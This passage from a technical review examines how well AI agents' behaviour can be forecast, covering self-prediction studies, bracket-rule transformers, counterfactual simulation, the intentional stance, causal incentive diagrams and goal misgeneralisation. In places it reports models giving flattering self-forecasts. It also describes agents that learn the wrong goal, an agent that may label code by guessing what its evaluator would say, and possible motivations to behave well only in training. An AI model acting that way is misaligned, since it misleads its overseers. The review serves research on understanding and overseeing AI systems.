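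The largest recent test is less encouraging. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared what nine models said they would do with what they did on nine evaluations of behaviours such as bias, lying under pressure, and breaking rules while using tools. The three most advanced models ran both with and without reasoning. Each model estimated how often it would behave in a given way under different conditions, for example how often it would abandon a correct answer in different school subjects when a user objected. The table gives the average correlation between these forecasts and the measured rates.

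| Basis of the forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, given its measured record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| The model's answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
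| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself worked no better than asking it about AI agents in general, and looking at how other models had behaved worked best. Claude Sonnet 4, a different model from the target, forecast the target's behavior better than the target did when given the target's measured record (0.28 against 0.19).

This isn't because the models all behave alike. On two evaluations of tool-using agents, most of the reliable variation was specific to each model, yet the models' answers about themselves, based on a description, had correlations of only 0.01 and 0.08. Self-knowledge couldn't have added much in some other evaluations, such as the one on which subjects the models found difficult, because their behaviour there was very similar.

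Asking models about "you" consistently made their answers more flattering. For harmful behaviours, their estimates from a description were 15 percentage points lower when the question was about themselves rather than a generic agent. The advanced models' self-forecasts weren't detectably better than the smaller models', though the data can't rule out a modest improvement.

Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on their own records, following Binder and colleagues. The models got better at the kind of self-forecast they had trained on, but not at forecasting other behaviours or at answering when asked in other ways. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model can learn to report an answer it is already computing for one prompt, but that no single computation contains its rate of some behaviour across many situations. This explanation fits the pattern in both studies, but neither tests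 it directly.

The training also changed the behaviour the models were forecasting, so a model could describe how it acted before training. Binder and colleagues had seen a similar slight shift, and scored each model against its behaviour after training. Training an agent to forecast itself is therefore an intervention in that agent, even when the forecast is the only goal. Levy and colleagues avoid this by training a separate copy and leaving the agent's weights unchanged.

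## Forecasting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers scored most of the forecasts described so far on inputs similar to those used to fit the forecaster. When He and Jiralerspong tested their forecaster on less familiar prompts, its accuracy dropped. Inputs are out of distribution if they differ systematically from those used to train the agent or to fit the forecaster. Behaviour on such inputs is harder to forecast because training does little to determine it. Two models can behave the same way on every familiar input and still follow different rules on unfamiliar ones.

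*Exactness at Inference* (2026) illustrates the problem with a tiny network that learns the curve x² from points between −3 and 3. The network can only produce straight segments joined end to end, and the data determine where they go. There are no data beyond 3, so the last segment continues in a straight line. If its slope is about 6, the network outputs about 51 at x = 10, where the correct value is 100, and nothing in the output shows that it is an extrapolation.

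Reading an agent's internals is most useful when the unfamiliar input hasn't arrived yet or nobody has thought of it, since otherwise someone could just run the network on it.

### Two rules that agree on every training string

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, created this situation on purpose. They trained models to accept or reject strings of brackets, using data that fit two different rules. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j characters of a string of length n. The rules are:

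Counting rule: accept if o(n) = c(n)

Nesting rule: accept if o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j

| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | Accept | Accept | Yes |
| ((() | Reject | Reject | Yes |
| )( | Accept | Reject | No |

The string ")(" has one bracket of each kind, so the counting rule accepts it. The nesting rule rejects it because the closing bracket comes before the opening one. Li and colleagues left all such strings out of the training data, so a model could get every training string right with either rule.

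They trained 270 small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) on 200,000 different strings. The models had one to three layers and two or four attention heads per layer. They also differed in weight decay (a training penalty that keeps weights small), random starting weights and the order of the data. All reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings like those in training.

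The researchers then tested the models on 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but bad nesting. Sixty-six models accepted every string, as the counting rule requires. Twenty-eight rejected at least 90% of them, but only three rejected them all. Changing only the starting weights or the data order could shift the rejection rate by more than 90 percentage points.

On unfamiliar strings, eighteen of the one-layer models instead accepted any string that began with an opening bracket and rejected the rest. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, because it wrongly accepts half of those they should reject. Li and colleagues suspect that the models picked up the rule early in training and later learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. A forecaster who considered only the counting and nesting rules would have been wrong about all eighteen models.

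### Reading the rule from attention

These models output their answer at a marker after the last bracket. At that marker, each attention head gives the earlier positions weights that add up to 1. Li and colleagues looked for heads whose weights followed the nesting structure.

The researchers called a bracket a violation if closing brackets outnumber opening ones up to and including that bracket. In the familiar string "()))", the third and fourth brackets are violations. A head that gives the four brackets weights of 0.05, 0.05, 0.45 and 0.45 separates the violations from the rest, and so does a head that gives the violations the lower weights. They classed a head as hierarchical if it separated the two groups in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both violations and other brackets.

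The forecast was that a model with at least one hierarchical head would follow the nesting rule on new strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the badly nested strings. The forecast missed 32% of the models that rejected most of these strings, because they had no such head. One-layer models never had hierarchical heads and never learned the nesting rule.

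Li and colleagues also compared this forecast with one based only on how each model was built and trained. The table gives AUROCs for forecasting whether an unseen model follows the nesting rule.

| Basis of the forecast | Random split of models | Unseen depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads, weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

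In the random split, the researchers fitted the forecasters on 150 models and tested them on the other 120. Forecasts based on the training settings and how similar models had turned out were more accurate than forecasts based on the network's internals, because depth and weight decay matter so much here.

In the last column, the researchers held out all 30 models that shared one combination of depth and weight decay. This choice nearly guarantees a result close to the 0.54 for training settings, because the held-out models differed only in their random seeds and their number of heads, which hardly affects the rule. The 0.73 for attention on familiar strings is more informative, because it shows that attention can distinguish between models trained in nearly the same way, though far from reliably.

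Running each model on a few strings like ")(" would have revealed its rule much more easily. The experiment is therefore a proof of principle for cases where nobody knows which inputs to try.

### The same test with English questions

Li and colleagues repeated the test on 79 language models with about 19 million weights each, trained to turn statements into questions. A model should turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" It can do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. In every training sentence, the first auxiliary is also the main clause's auxiliary.

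The rules turn "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into different questions. Moving the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main clause's auxiliary produces "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

The presence of a particular kind of attention head predicted which models would follow the main-clause rule, with an AUROC of 0.76. The head had to be in the first three layers and, on at least 80% of familiar sentences, put more than 20% of its attention on the main clause's auxiliary just before the question began. The models differed essentially only in their random seeds, so their training settings can't explain the result.

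The head was less impressive as a yes-or-no forecast. Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head, and 76% of those followed the main-clause rule. Such a head was present in 85% of all the models that followed the rule. These figures imply that about 53 models followed it, so forecasting that every model would do so would have been right 67% of the time. Forecasts based on the head would have been right about 72% of the time.

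### A feature that forecasts a rule and works against it

A hierarchical head seems to help the model check nesting. To test this, Li and colleagues ablated the attention patterns in the bracket models by forcing every head to attend equally to all earlier positions. They then counted how many badly nested strings each model still rejected.

Some heads consistently attend to violations. Models with these heads rejected fewer badly nested strings after the ablation, as expected if the heads help to detect bad nesting. Other heads, which Li and colleagues call sign-matching, attend to violations if the last bracket is a violation, and to the other brackets if it isn't. Models with sign-matching heads also tended to follow the nesting rule, but the ablation made them reject more badly nested strings. So one could forecast from these heads' attention patterns that a model would follow the rule,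 even though the heads made the model worse at following it. The results were similar when the researchers ablated one head at a time, and when they replaced each head's attention with its average pattern.

Li and colleagues sorted these heads by their behaviour on the unfamiliar strings, but a forecaster has to sort them by their behaviour on familiar ones. The two don't always match. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to attending to violations on unfamiliar ones. When the researchers sorted the heads by familiar behaviour, ablating either kind tended to make models reject fewer badly nested strings. The reversal is therefore well supported for patterns seen on the new strings, but not for the patterns the forecast used.

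In the English models, ablating the predictive heads changed the average rate of main-clause questions by less than one percentage point, so the models that had these heads apparently didn't depend on them. The heads forecast a behaviour without causing it, like the copy of the rhyme that Ma and Rui found at Llama's line break.

A feature can help forecast a behaviour even if it makes that behaviour less likely. For example, people who take blood-pressure medication have higher blood pressure than average, although the medication lowers it. Similarly, suppose that models with a certain head reject 80% of badly nested strings, that they would reject 90% without it, and that all other models reject 10%. The head lowers the rejection rate in every model that has it, but finding one is still strong evidence that the model follows the nesting rule.

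A feature can be used to forecast a behaviour only if something makes the two occur together, and here training does so. Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads may be a by-product of learning the nesting rule, or may serve some purpose on familiar strings and malfunction on others.

A forecast based on a by-product may fail if training changes, because the by-product and the rule may no longer occur together. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, found that small changes to the bracket data can change which rule models learn. Their theory predicts that training favours the simpler of two solutions that fit equally well, so they estimated how each training string affects the complexity of each solution. They then added more strings of particular kinds, all of which the two rules still classified the same way, and trained 100 new models on each version of the data.

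With the original data, the models rejected 31% of badly nested strings on average. Adding strings that were properly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end cut this to 0.4%. Adding strings with nearly equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but mostly bad nesting raised it to 49.7%. This second change worked mainly by making the nesting solution simpler, although Wang and Murfet had meant it to make the counting solution more complex. Their method changes training and does not forecast what a finished model will do, but the retrained models would be a good test of whether hierarchical heads still forecast the rule when the data change.

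### Ablation on familiar inputs is a poor guide to unfamiliar ones

Li and colleagues found that ablation could greatly change how a bracket model handled unfamiliar strings while lowering accuracy on familiar ones by only 0.6% on average. Across models, the effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings had a correlation of just 0.24. The researchers suggest that the models have backup mechanisms that make up for the lost attention patterns on familiar strings but fail on unfamiliar ones.

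The correlation may be low partly because accuracy on familiar strings stayed close to 100% for nearly every model, which left little variation to correlate with anything. Either way, an engineer who removes a component and sees no change on ordinary inputs can't conclude that the agent's behaviour will also stay the same on unusual ones.

### Forecasting whether an answer is correct

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about causes. They argue that the most reliable features for predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs are the ones the model uses to produce its answers.

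They forecast whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, would be right on five tasks:

- picking the name that appears only once in a short passage
- judging whether a price falls within a range
- naming the country a city is in
- answering multiple-choice exam questions
- obeying an instruction to reveal nothing about Harry Potter

The researchers then made each task's prompts unfamiliar in two ways, by changing details that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the currency symbol, the spelling or the language. They couldn't check the model's training data, so they counted prompts as unfamiliar if they were unlike the ones on which they had studied the model's mechanism. The model's accuracy fell in all ten cases, most sharply from 98% to 71%.

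Their more successful method is counterfactual simulation. Take the prompt "Then, Anna and Ben were working at the office. Ben decided to give a pen to", where the right answer is Anna. Earlier research on this task suggested that models first work out whether the answer is the first or the second name, and then copy the name from that position. The method uses this as follows:

1. Find the part of the activations that encodes the position. The researchers take pairs of familiar prompts that the model answers correctly and copy a candidate part from one run into the other. If they copy it from a prompt whose answer is the second name into the Anna and Ben prompt, and the answer changes to Ben, the part encodes the position.
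2. Run the model on an unfamiliar prompt and record its answer. Suppose the prompt is a reworded story about Carla and David, and the model answers "David", the second name.
3. Copy the position part from that run into runs on several familiar prompts.
4. Count how many of those runs now give the second name. If nine out of ten do, the score is 0.9, and the forecast is that "David" is correct.

In symbols, if r_familiar and r_new are the activations from the two runs, the copying step produces

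r = (I − QᵀQ) r_familiar + QᵀQ r_new

The matrix QᵀQ keeps only the part that encodes the position, and I − QᵀQ keeps everything else. Q is trained so that the copied runs give the expected answers.

The method assumes that a model is probably right when it reaches its answer in the usual way. If the model guessed "David", or got there by some other route, the copied part may not encode "second", and then the familiar runs won't agree. The method will probably miss cases where the model encodes the wrong position and then uses it, because the familiar runs will agree with the wrong answer and the score will be high.

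Value probing uses the same part of the activations without copying it anywhere. The researchers train a classifier to tell "first" from "second" on familiar prompts that the model answered correctly, so they need no examples of wrong answers. On a new prompt, the score is the higher of the classifier's two probabilities. A score of 0.98 suggests that the activations clearly encode one value and that the model will probably be right. A score of 0.55 suggests that the activations lie between the two values, or far from both, and that the model will probably be wrong.

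The table gives AUROCs on the name task, for familiar prompts and for prompts in which the names are those of ancient Chinese poets.

| Method | Familiar names | Chinese names |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Value probing | 0.804 | 0.611 |
| Model's confidence in its first words | 0.935 | 0.767 |
| Correctness probe at the last prompt token | 0.822 | 0.607 |

Counterfactual simulation performed best in eight of the ten unfamiliar settings, and it improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Value probing was only occasionally competitive.

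Counterfactual simulation's advantage over the model's confidence grew as prompts became harder for the model. In one version of the city task, the prompt gave two example cities from one country before asking about a city elsewhere. With Vietnamese examples, the model was right 89% of the time, and both confidence and simulation had AUROCs of about 0.9. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the AUROC for confidence fell to 0.69, while the AUROC for simulation stayed at 0.92.

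Simulation did worse where the researchers knew less about the mechanism. The exam questions cover subjects from law to algebra and share little except the multiple-choice format. On familiar exam questions, simulation scored 0.785, slightly below the 0.810 for the model's confidence.

Counterfactual simulation is mostly a method for reading a model, but it needs an intervention for every forecast. It overwrites activations in separate runs on familiar prompts, so an operator could run the method on a copy without affecting the running agent. The method can start only after the model has answered, so it forecasts whether an answer will prove correct, not what the answer will be. Value probing can sometimes give its score before the model writes anything.

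Huang and colleagues also don't include the baseline of solving the problem and comparing answers. Anyone can see which name appears once or whether a price is within a range. Internals would add more on questions that are hard to check, but researchers are also least likely to know the mechanism behind those.

### Whether the two findings conflict

Li and colleagues found that heads in the English models could be used to forecast the rule, although removing them changed almost nothing. Huang and colleagues imply that only features a model uses can reliably signal how it will behave, which doesn't fit this result if it is meant as a general claim. Most of the apparent conflict arises because the two studies forecast different things.

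Huang and colleagues follow one model across many prompts and have to read its activations on the unfamiliar prompt itself. A feature that merely accompanied correct answers on familiar prompts may stop doing so when the wording changes. This seems to have happened to the feature read by the probe at the last prompt token, whose AUROC on the name task fell to 0.444, below chance, when the researchers reworded the prompt. A feature that the model needs to answer correctly is more likely to remain informative.

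Li and colleagues compare many models and read each one only on familiar strings. Their forecast requires only that training tends to produce sign-matching heads in the same models that learn the nesting rule, so it can succeed even though a quarter of these heads change their behaviour on new strings.

A part of a model can help cause a behaviour and still be of little use for forecasting it. Huang and colleagues found parts of the early layers that strongly affected the answer but only weakly predicted whether it was correct. They think the model computes these parts properly even when it later makes a mistake.

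Huang and colleagues' approach is more relevant to an operator with one deployed model and a stream of unusual prompts. A developer choosing between many trained versions of a model might find Li and colleagues' approach more relevant, provided the developer has seen how similar versions behaved.

### From small models to deployed agents

Neither study shows that anyone can forecast what a large deployed agent will do in an unfamiliar situation. Li and colleagues knew the two main rules in advance and could train hundreds of models to compare, but nobody can do that with a frontier model. Their bracket models had at most about 153,000 weights, and they note that individual heads probably matter less in larger networks. Huang and colleagues needed a known mechanism for each task, and they didn't run counterfactual simulation on a 70-billion-parameter model because it required too much computation.

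The tasks are also much simpler than an agent's work. Each consists of one prompt and one response, whereas an agent that browses the web or edits files creates many of its own later inputs, some of which can be unfamiliar. Forecasting that a model will be wrong is also less informative than forecasting what it will do, because there are usually many ways to be wrong.

Other work suggests that the signal also exists outside toy problems. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in realistic settings, attention patterns alone can indicate whether a language model's predictions are correct. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026), Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues ranked 48 image classifiers trained on some styles, such as photos and cartoons, by how well they would recognise objects in an unseen style, such as sketches.

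For each type of object, Banerjee and colleagues extracted the circuit that the network uses to recognise it, meaning the small set of connected parts that does most of the work. They then compared circuits between the training styles. If S_ij is the similarity between the circuit for class i in one style and the circuit for class j in another, a model's score is

CAS = (average of S_ii) − (average of S_ij for i ≠ j)

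If two classes have same-class similarities of 0.8 and 0.7 and cross-class similarities of 0.2 and 0.3, the score is the difference between their averages, 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. A high score means that the network uses similar circuits to recognise a dog in a photo and in a cartoon, and a different circuit for horses.

On a standard set of pictures in four styles, this score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on the unseen style. The correlation was 0.73 for accuracy on held-out pictures in the training styles, which can be measured without access to internals. But the 48 models differed in architecture and training method, and models trained by the same method tended to have similar scores and accuracy. A forecaster who knew only the training method might therefore have ranked the models fairly well, just as training settings alone gave the best forecasts in the random split of bracket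 models. The score also ranks models and doesn't forecast what a model will do with a particular picture.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and that researchers should judge them partly by such forecasts. One of their examples resembles the bracket task. A translation model's training data contain only male doctors and no other men. A neuron that makes the model choose masculine words could be responding to doctors or to men, and the training data can't show which. The two readings imply different behaviour on a sentence about a female doctor, so that sentence can test them.

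Lee and colleagues offer an argument rather than new experiments, and their judgement that attention fails all three requirements seems too harsh. Li and colleagues' claim about hierarchical heads was falsifiable, and it forecast the behaviour of models held out from the analysis. The criticism is fairer for the common practice of guessing what a model is doing from a picture of its attention.

Their most practical suggestion is to use internals to decide what to test. Someone who noticed that certain heads respond to closing brackets that come too early might think to run a copy of the model on ")(" to see which rule the model follows.

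## Forecasting from goals, beliefs and incentives

A forecaster who knows an agent's goal can sometimes predict its behavior while knowing little about its internals. If a language model is known to be trying to reach the goal square of a maze, its moves can be forecast by finding the shortest route. In Arghal and colleagues' mazes, this probably worked about as well as decoding the next move from activations. Such a forecast needs no access to the network, but it depends on the agent's goal and its beliefs about its surroundings, and watching the agent doesn't always reveal either.

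### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguishes three ways to predict what a system will do. From the physical stance, one works it out from the system's physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that the system will do what its makers built it to do. Most people can tell from the dial when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The intentional stance is useful when even the design is out of reach, and it has four steps:

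1. Treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose. The default is every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience has made available.
3. Work out what it ought to want.
4. Forecast that it will do whatever best serves those wants, given those beliefs.

Dennett gives the example of a chess computer that won't take an opponent's knight because it would then lose its rook. An observer can forecast this without seeing any of its code.

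Dennett also holds, in *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), that any system this strategy predicts reliably really does have beliefs, "whatever its innards". John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, argued more modestly in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) that concepts like belief are meaningful only within approximate theories. A forecaster doesn't have to agree with Dennett to use the strategy, because an approximate theory can still forecast well.

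Forecasting from goals and beliefs can even have an advantage over a complete reading of the internals. Lancaster University's *Instrumentalism 2* quotes a passage in which Dennett imagines a Martian who predicts people by tracking their physics and an Earthling who predicts them from their beliefs and desires. When someone gets out of a car and buys a bottle in a shop, the Earthling knows that this person will get back into the car, and doesn't need to follow the many small physical events on the way, most of which don't affect the result.

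The weak point of this method is its assumption that the agent is rational. Dennett starts from perfect rationality and revises downward, but knowing an agent's goal isn't enough to predict which mistakes it will make. A forecaster who treated Leela as a rational chess player would have wrongly expected it to play the winning moves in Sandmann and colleagues' forgotten puzzles. Someone who assumed that Qwen3-1.7B calls tools only when it needs them would have failed to predict most of its calls on easy tasks.

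### Forecasting the winner but not the moves

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, pointed out that authors can't write realistically about characters much more intelligent than themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, applied this to forecasting. An amateur who could always predict a grandmaster's next move from the board could play those moves and would be as good as the grandmaster. So the amateur can't predict the moves reliably, but can still be nearly certain that the grandmaster will win.

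Chess ratings put numbers on the second half of this. In the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a draw counts as half a win. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91 and a lead of 800 gives 0.99, whatever moves either side plays. The result is easier to forecast than the moves because very many different games end in a win, and a strong player can adjust when one plan fails.

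An operator often cares about the actions an agent takes, as well as the outcome. Someone who knows that a self-driving car is good at saving travel time can forecast that it will arrive early. It is harder to forecast whether the car will run a red light on the way, especially if it drives in ways its designers wouldn't have thought of.

Yudkowsky's argument applies only to people who forecast by thinking about chess themselves. An engineer with a copy of a deterministic engine can forecast every move by running it, without knowing the rules.

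### Incentives in a causal diagram

Incentive analysis is meant to help predict how an agent will reach an outcome, as well as the outcome itself, by identifying what the agent would benefit from observing or changing. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) do this with causal influence diagrams, in which each node is a variable and each arrow is a direct causal influence. One node is the agent's decision, at least one is its utility (what it is trying to maximise), and the rest describe its surroundings. Arrows into the decision show what the agent observes before it chooses.

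One of their examples is a system that picks posts to show a user and gets its reward from clicks. It has six arrows:

- original opinions → the system's model of the user
- the system's model of the user → posts
- original opinions → later opinions
- posts → later opinions
- posts → clicks
- later opinions → clicks

A variable has value of information if the agent could get more clicks, on average, by seeing it before choosing. The user's original opinions can have value of information because they affect later opinions and the system's model of the original opinions may be wrong. An optimal system would therefore use a direct reading of the original opinions if someone provided one. In general, observing a variable can help the agent only if the variable carries information about the utility that the agent's choice and other observations don't already supply.

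A variable has an instrumental control incentive if the agent can gain utility by influencing it. This is possible only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the utility. Later opinions lie on such a chain, but original opinions don't, because nothing the system posts can change them. The system would get more clicks if it could choose the original opinions, but that doesn't help predict what it will do. An earlier version of the framework, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), leaves out variables the agent can't influence because incentives ought to predict behaviour.

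Suppose that political posts make a calm user angry and that ordinary posts don't. The click rates might be:

| | Calm user | Angry user |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts | 20% | 60% |
| Ordinary posts | 30% | 35% |

An optimal system shows political posts, which make the user angry and earn a 60% click rate. To check whether the system gains by controlling opinions, Everitt and colleagues ask what the click rate would be if the user saw the same posts but held the opinions that ordinary posts would have left. It would be 20%. The 40-percentage-point difference comes entirely from the change in opinion, and without that change the system would have done better with ordinary posts.

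Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for predicted clicks, using a separate model of what the user, with their original opinions, would have clicked on. In this example, political posts would then score 20% and ordinary posts 30%, so an optimal system would show ordinary posts. The reward no longer depends on the user's later opinions, so the system gains nothing by changing them. The posts could still change those opinions as a side effect, which the analysis doesn't rule out because it covers only effects that the agent gains from.

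The method is better at ruling incentives out than at finding them. If no chain runs through a variable, the agent can't gain by influencing it, whatever the numbers are. If there is a chain, some numbers would create an incentive, but the actual ones may not. For example, if angry users clicked on only 25% of political posts, an optimal system would stick to ordinary posts. Everitt and colleagues also note that their results can't be used to tell which of two incentives is stronger.

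Three assumptions connect the diagram to what a trained agent does:

- The utility node is the agent's actual objective.
- The agent is close to optimal. The definitions cover only optimal policies, and a mediocre recommender may never discover that anger increases clicks.
- The diagram is correct. Engineers know some of the arrows because they built the system, but whether posts change opinions is a question about people, and the answer may change over time.

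The second and third are matters of degree, and better testing can help with both. The first is the most troublesome for learned agents, because developers choose the training objective but not what the agent ends up pursuing.

### When the agent has learned a different goal

In the video game CoinRun, an agent earns its reward by reaching a coin. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes how researchers trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agents learned to go right. An incentive diagram for this game would have a chain from the agent's moves through the coin to the reward. The diagram would correctly describe the training, but a forecaster who relied on it would wrongly expect the agents to go to the coin when it was placed elsewhere.

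Langosco, Koch and their co-authors named this failure goal misgeneralisation in 2022. According to the summary of their work in *The Veto Variable* (2026), the agent keeps its abilities in new situations but uses them for the wrong goal, even though the designers specified the reward correctly. The intentional stance still works on such an agent if the forecaster attributes to it the goal it actually learned. Someone who knew that the CoinRun agents' goal was to go right could have predicted their behaviour quite well.

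*Institutional AI* also describes a game with keys and chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. An agent that valued keys for their own sake would therefore have scored about as well as one that valued opening chests. When the proportions were reversed, the trained agents collected all the keys, though they could use only half of them.

In cases like these, the training data fit two goals, just as Li and colleagues' familiar brackets fit two rules. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives an example closer to current uses of AI, in which an agent learns to label code as correct or incorrect. As long as the human evaluator catches every bug, the agent earns the same reward whether it labels honestly or guesses what the evaluator would say. The two strategies lead to different labels when the code has flaws too subtle for the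 evaluator to catch. The paper proves more generally that training in an environment ambiguous between goals may produce an agent with the wrong one.

### Forecasting goals from the training history

A forecaster who can't assume that an agent has the goal it was trained on might still forecast its actual goal from its training history. Brown and Young (2026) tried this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, with agents that learned to find coloured shapes in small mazes. Twelve agents learned to find a single object, such as a red cross. Another 96 learned to find one object and were then trained on another.

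Brown and Young then put two objects in each maze, a setup these agents had never seen. They ran 100 episodes for each of 276 object pairs and recorded which object the agent reached first. Some objects had a colour or shape that appeared in no agent's training.

Their first question was whether the agents had anything like consistent preferences in this new situation. They gave each object a score for each agent, and modelled the chance of choosing A over B as

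1 / (1 + e^−(score(A) − score(B)))

which is the Elo formula on a different scale. With scores fitted on three-quarters of the pairs, the model correctly forecast which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Nothing in training required this consistency. It suggests that the intentional stance can summarise an agent's behaviour even in situations the agent wasn't trained for. But the scores come from watching each agent in those situations, so this result doesn't show that anyone could have forecast its preferences from its training.

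The preferences were clearly related to training. Shape mattered more than colour, so an agent trained to find red crosses tended to choose crosses of other colours over other red objects. Goals learned in the first stage often persisted after the second. If the two training objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, and valued the second object's new feature much less than it otherwise would have. The order of the stages could therefore change the agent's final preferences a lot.

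To forecast preferences from the training history alone, Brown and Young represent an agent by a few numbers and simulate how training would change them. At each simulated step, the numbers move in the direction that would earn more reward. A simplified case shows how this accounts for the pattern. Suppose the agent's interest in an object is the value it places on the colour plus the value it places on the shape:

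- Training on red crosses raises the values of red and of crosses until the agent reaches nearly every red cross, after which there is little more reward to gain.
- If black crosses come next, the value of crosses already earns most of the reward, so black gains little.
- If black rings come next instead, the values of black and of rings both have to grow, but nothing pushes down the values of red and crosses, so the old goal persists.

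Brown and Young report that the method forecasts preferences accurately and extends to types of training history it wasn't fitted on. They used 298 agents, some of which trained with a distracting object in the maze. The forecasts don't require access to the agents' internals.

A forecaster using this method has to know in advance which features an agent might come to value. In these mazes, colour and shape are obvious candidates because the researchers varied nothing else about the objects. In CoinRun, the feature that mattered was the direction of travel, and a forecaster who had listed only the coin's properties would have missed it.

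The list of candidate motivations is much longer for a language model. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations*, a research proposal from 2026, discusses a "behavioural selection model" that Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2025 to reason about which motivations training would favour. The language model might pursue whatever training rewards, behave well in training for the sake of some other goal, or have a jumble of separate drives. These possibilities may all fit the training equally well and still lead to different behaviour after deployment. If so, knowing the training incentives narrows the possibilities but isn't enough to determine which one is true.

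*From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* suggests reconstructing the priorities a model actually follows from its behaviour, explanations and internals. It calls this inverse constitution learning, after the written constitutions that some developers use to guide training. So far this is a plan with no results.

### Two world models that fit the same data

A forecaster who knows an agent's goal may still be unsure of the agent's beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much an observer can infer in that situation. They assume that the agent chooses whatever its world model predicts will earn the most utility on average. The observer knows the utility function and has seen how every available decision turns out in the training environment, but can't see the world model.

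They also assume that the agent is grounded. This means that, for every decision, the probabilities in its world model match the ones that hold in the training environment:

P̂_d(V) = P_d(V)

Here d is a decision, V is all the variables in the environment, and the hat marks the agent's own beliefs. If treatment 1 works for 60% of patients in training, a grounded medical agent expects it to work for 60%. The agent can still be wrong about what would happen if something in the environment changed.

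Suppose someone does change the environment. The agent's preference gap between decisions d and d* is the utility it expects from d minus the utility it expects from d*. The observer can rule out d* if there is a decision d for which this gap is positive under every world model that fits the data. The agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. Weak predictability can be enough for safety if the observer can rule out the dangerous decision.

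The medical example has two treatments, 0 and 1, and a blood-pressure variable that is either 0 or 1. Patients come in five equally common types, which the observer can't tell apart. The first four columns below describe training. The others give the outcomes that two world models predict if a second drug fixes everyone's blood pressure at 1.

| Type | Usual blood pressure | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 | Model A: treatment 0 | Model A: treatment 1 | Model B: treatment 0 | Model B: treatment 1 |
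|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Fails | Works | Fails | Works | Fails | Works |
| 2 | 0 | Fails | Works | Fails | Fails | Works | Fails |
| 3 | 0 | Works | Fails | Fails | Works | Works | Fails |
| 4 | 1 | Works | Works | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| 5 | 0 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Works | Works | Fails |

In training, treatment 1 works for three types in five and treatment 0 for two, so an agent with either model prefers treatment 1. Both models fit the training data perfectly. Once the second drug fixes blood pressure at 1, they disagree:

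- Under model A, treatment 1 works for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%, so the preference gap for treatment 1 is +0.6.
- Under model B, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%, so the gap is −0.4.

An agent with model A would keep choosing treatment 1, while an agent with model B would switch to treatment 0. More observations from training wouldn't distinguish the two models. They differ only about types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure was always 0 in training, so nobody has seen how the treatments work on them when it is 1.

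### When an observer can rule a decision out

Theorem 1 of Bellot and colleagues gives the exact condition for weak predictability when someone fixes a variable Z at a known value z. If the outcome Y is either 0 or 1 and the agent has no further information about the case, the condition reduces to

P_d(Z = z, Y = 1) + P_d*(Z = z, Y = 0) > 1

The observer can rule out d* if this holds for some other decision d, and otherwise can't.

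The condition comes from comparing the worst case for d with the best case for d*. The data determine what happens to people whose Z was already z. A world model can assign any outcomes to the rest, so in the worst case d fails for all of them and d* works for all of them. The lowest possible success rate for d is therefore P_d(Z = z, Y = 1), and the highest for d* is 1 − P_d*(Z = z, Y = 0). If the first is greater than the second, d has the higher success rate under every world model that fits the data.

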